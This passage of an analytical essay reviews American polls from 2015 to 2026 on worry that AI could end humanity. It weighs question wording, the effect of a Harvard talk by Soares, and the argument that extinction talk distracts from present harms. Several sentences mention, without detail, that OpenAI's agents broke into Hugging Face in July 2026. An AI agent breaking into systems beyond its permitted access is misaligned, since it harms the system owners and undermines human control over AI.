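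The joint warnings of 2023 can't explain the increase, because Monmouth finished its second poll nearly two months before the pause letter and four months before the statement on extinction. ChatGPT had been out for two months by then, and 60 per cent of the respondents had heard of it. Yet people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. Americans' overall view of AI had barely changed. Forty-one per cent expected it to do more harm than good, compared with 42 per cent in 2015 and 39 per cent when another pollster asked the same question in 1987.

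The order of the questions may have raised the level of worry in both polls. Monmouth asked whether it was a good idea to let machines choose military targets or oversee the safety of nuclear power plants shortly before it asked about human existence. Both questions make a disaster easier to imagine. Monmouth also asked them in 2015, so they should have had less effect on the change between the two polls.

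Our World in Data notes that long series of comparable answers about AI are rare. Another such series began on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, when the polling company YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. The marketing website MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published the next two.

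| Date | Americans surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in the twenty months after the first poll and then partly recovered. If the 2023 warnings alarmed the public, the effect seems to have faded. The last poll has a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll had a similar sample size, the rise from 37 to 43 per cent is only slightly larger than sampling error alone could easily produce.

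In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed limits on its development. This may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried, but the poll can't show that it did.

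Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks yearly the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has barely changed since. It was again 52 per cent when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Because the series is about AI in daily life, it may reflect fears about jobs or fake videos more than fears of extinction.

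### After the attack on Hugging Face

Three polls from the following autumn seem to disagree sharply. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, based on a poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

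Most of the disagreement between the polls disappears when the milder answers are left out. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38 per cent were "very" concerned and 35 per cent "somewhat". Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the Politico figure into 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. The stronger answers come to 38, 37 and 33 per cent. The match may be partly luck, because being very concerned about extinction is different from thinking it likely. Someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance could reasonably be very concerned, given what is at stake.

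It is harder to say how much the summer's events changed opinion. In a 2023 Quinnipiac poll, 54 per cent of respondents thought AI would threaten humanity and 31 per cent thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. Respondents had to choose between a threat and a benefit in that poll, so the rise from 54 to 73 per cent doesn't measure a change in opinion. Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed between March and September 2026.

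Even a clear increase would be hard to attribute to the incidents, because by late September the public had also heard Dario Amodei call for a slowdown and an Anthropic researcher say he had resigned because AI might wipe out humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults ending on 20 September, 69 per cent had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

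### Danger, priority and policy

In the October poll, extinction ranked well below more familiar problems. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own, the only one of the two close to Price's claim.

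In April 2023 YouGov found that more Americans worried about at least four other possible causes of human extinction than about AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 people could pick up to three of the likeliest causes, and 55 per cent picked nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic.

The gap is widest in a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken shortly before the July attack. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it was likely.

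Indifference is one possible explanation for the poll result. The poll's analysts suggested that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Some respondents may never have thought about the question until the pollster asked it, and others may see nothing they could do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control where AI was going.

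People also approve of a goal much more readily than they put it ahead of others. Kestin and Soares note in their Harvard study that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 with the scientists' statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The voters did not have to choose between that goal and others, such as cheaper housing.

In the Politico poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause in AI development, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. At least 15 per cent must therefore have seen a moderate or greater risk to humanity without supporting a pause. Support for stopping was lower when people could choose something milder. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will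 AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

Other polls also found majorities in favour of caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down.

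Most of this support predates the incidents. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), conducted between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 75 per cent of the 1,099 respondents already wanted more regulation. The support also has sources other than fear of extinction. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, adults under 35 were the age group least worried that AI could threaten human existence, at 46 per cent, but by far the most in favour of a federal agency to regulate it, at 76 per cent. Politicians who propose new rules for AI can expect broad support, but voters may not share Bengio's or Russell's reasoning.

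### The public and the experts

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares how 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters rated the likelihood and harm of 18 scenarios, from discrimination and lost privacy to an arms race and threats to human existence. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and they wanted slower AI development.

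Other surveys suggest that the public expects less powerful machines than experts do, so higher expectations do not seem to explain this. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public mostly predicted slower progress than the experts did. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 61 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", as Android Central (2025) reported.

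Many people who worry about AI and human survival must therefore have something other than superintelligence in mind, such as terrorists with AI-designed weapons, or else hold inconsistent views. Part of the worry may not be about AI in particular. When YouGov asked about the chance that "a technology" would end the human race, without mentioning AI, 41 per cent were concerned, which is within the range it found when it asked about AI. Some of these respondents may have been thinking of AI anyway, or of nuclear weapons.

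### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of the warnings often object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. A government occupied with superintelligence, for example, may have less time to help a woman turned down by a biased hiring program. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models made this objection to the pause letter in 2023. They pointed to exploited workers, a flood of fake text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI leave its documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible.

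*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge of distraction into steps and finds several of them doubtful. One version holds that warnings increase hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings, in which case silencing the warnings would not have reduced the investment. Extra investment also wouldn't necessarily make anyone ignore present harms such as bias. The paper accepts more of the criticism about technology executives, since those who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could well delay action on present harms. It also notes that companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

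Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the charge as it applies to ordinary readers. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not later choose the analysis with the most striking result. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how concerned they were about various dangers.

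Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This contradicts the charge that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from immediate harms. Participants in general were much more concerned about the immediate harms than the catastrophic risks.

YouGov's ordinary polling fits this result. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose by six points, and the share of people very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent. A poll can't show that one worry caused the other, but evidently neither replaced the other.

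However, reading a few headlines once is a mild treatment, and individuals can worry about several problems at once more easily than a legislature can pass laws on all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, research funding, the choice of experts or regulators' attention. A fund that gives a million dollars to research on loss of control can't spend the same money on studying biased hiring programs. Critics who are mainly concerned with institutions can therefore accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's findings, but they would need different evidence, such as a record of how grants and regulators' working hours changed after the 2023 statements.

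### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a much stronger warning than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Soares argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, asking, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

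About 180 people attended, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. Fifty-four gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which overstates the change.

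The effect depended on how much people already knew about the arguments:

| Knowledge before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers also became more confident in their answers. The experts' row reflects just two people who changed their minds, so it is almost no evidence about experts in general. The other three rows show the pattern one would expect if the arguments were new to some listeners and familiar to others. This pattern doesn't show whether the arguments are good, because a persuasive but mistaken talk would also affect newcomers most.

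The views of people who chose to attend the talk can't show what the public thinks. Before the talk, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, about 40 per cent agreed. AI had advanced between the two polls, but the difference in who was asked probably explains much of the gap.

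Self-selection matters less for measuring change, since Kestin and Soares compared each person's second answer with the same person's first. They could reasonably conclude that opinions shifted among people willing to spend an evening on the subject. They had no comparison group that heard a sceptic or a talk on something else, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the measured change is too large. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The second survey took place right after the event, so it can't show whether anyone was still more worried a month later.

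### From film robots to election news

Newspapers illustrated the Cambridge announcement of 2012 with robots from science fiction. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI. It found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and had remained more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. But worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI had grown in the later years. The change in coverage therefore began before the chatbots of the 2020s.

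Reports from 2026 treat the danger as part of ordinary politics. The *Los Angeles Times* carried an Associated Press article that called the risk of AI evading human control "once the stuff of science fiction" and discussed it alongside the midterm elections, data centres and competition with China. The Reuters article in *The Straits Times* mentioned the July attack, resignations at Anthropic and the House of Representatives' long recess. Reporters in 2012 had no such incidents or bills to write about. The Terminator still appeared in the Associated Press article, but the truck driver brought it up, not the reporter.

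Interest also crossed political lines. The left-wing site Common Dreams and the right-wing Blaze Media both covered the Politico poll within days. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described everyone who saw a moderate or greater risk as afraid. Blaze Media stressed how similar the two parties' answers were, and noted that a belief isn't true just because many people hold it.

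These examples can't show what most coverage was like in 2026. That would take a systematic count like the one Fast and Horvitz made. They do show that more serious reporting can still be inaccurate. *The Argument* treated people who left AI out of their top two issues as not caring about it, and Common Dreams treated people who saw a moderate risk as afraid. Their headlines give opposite impressions of the same public.
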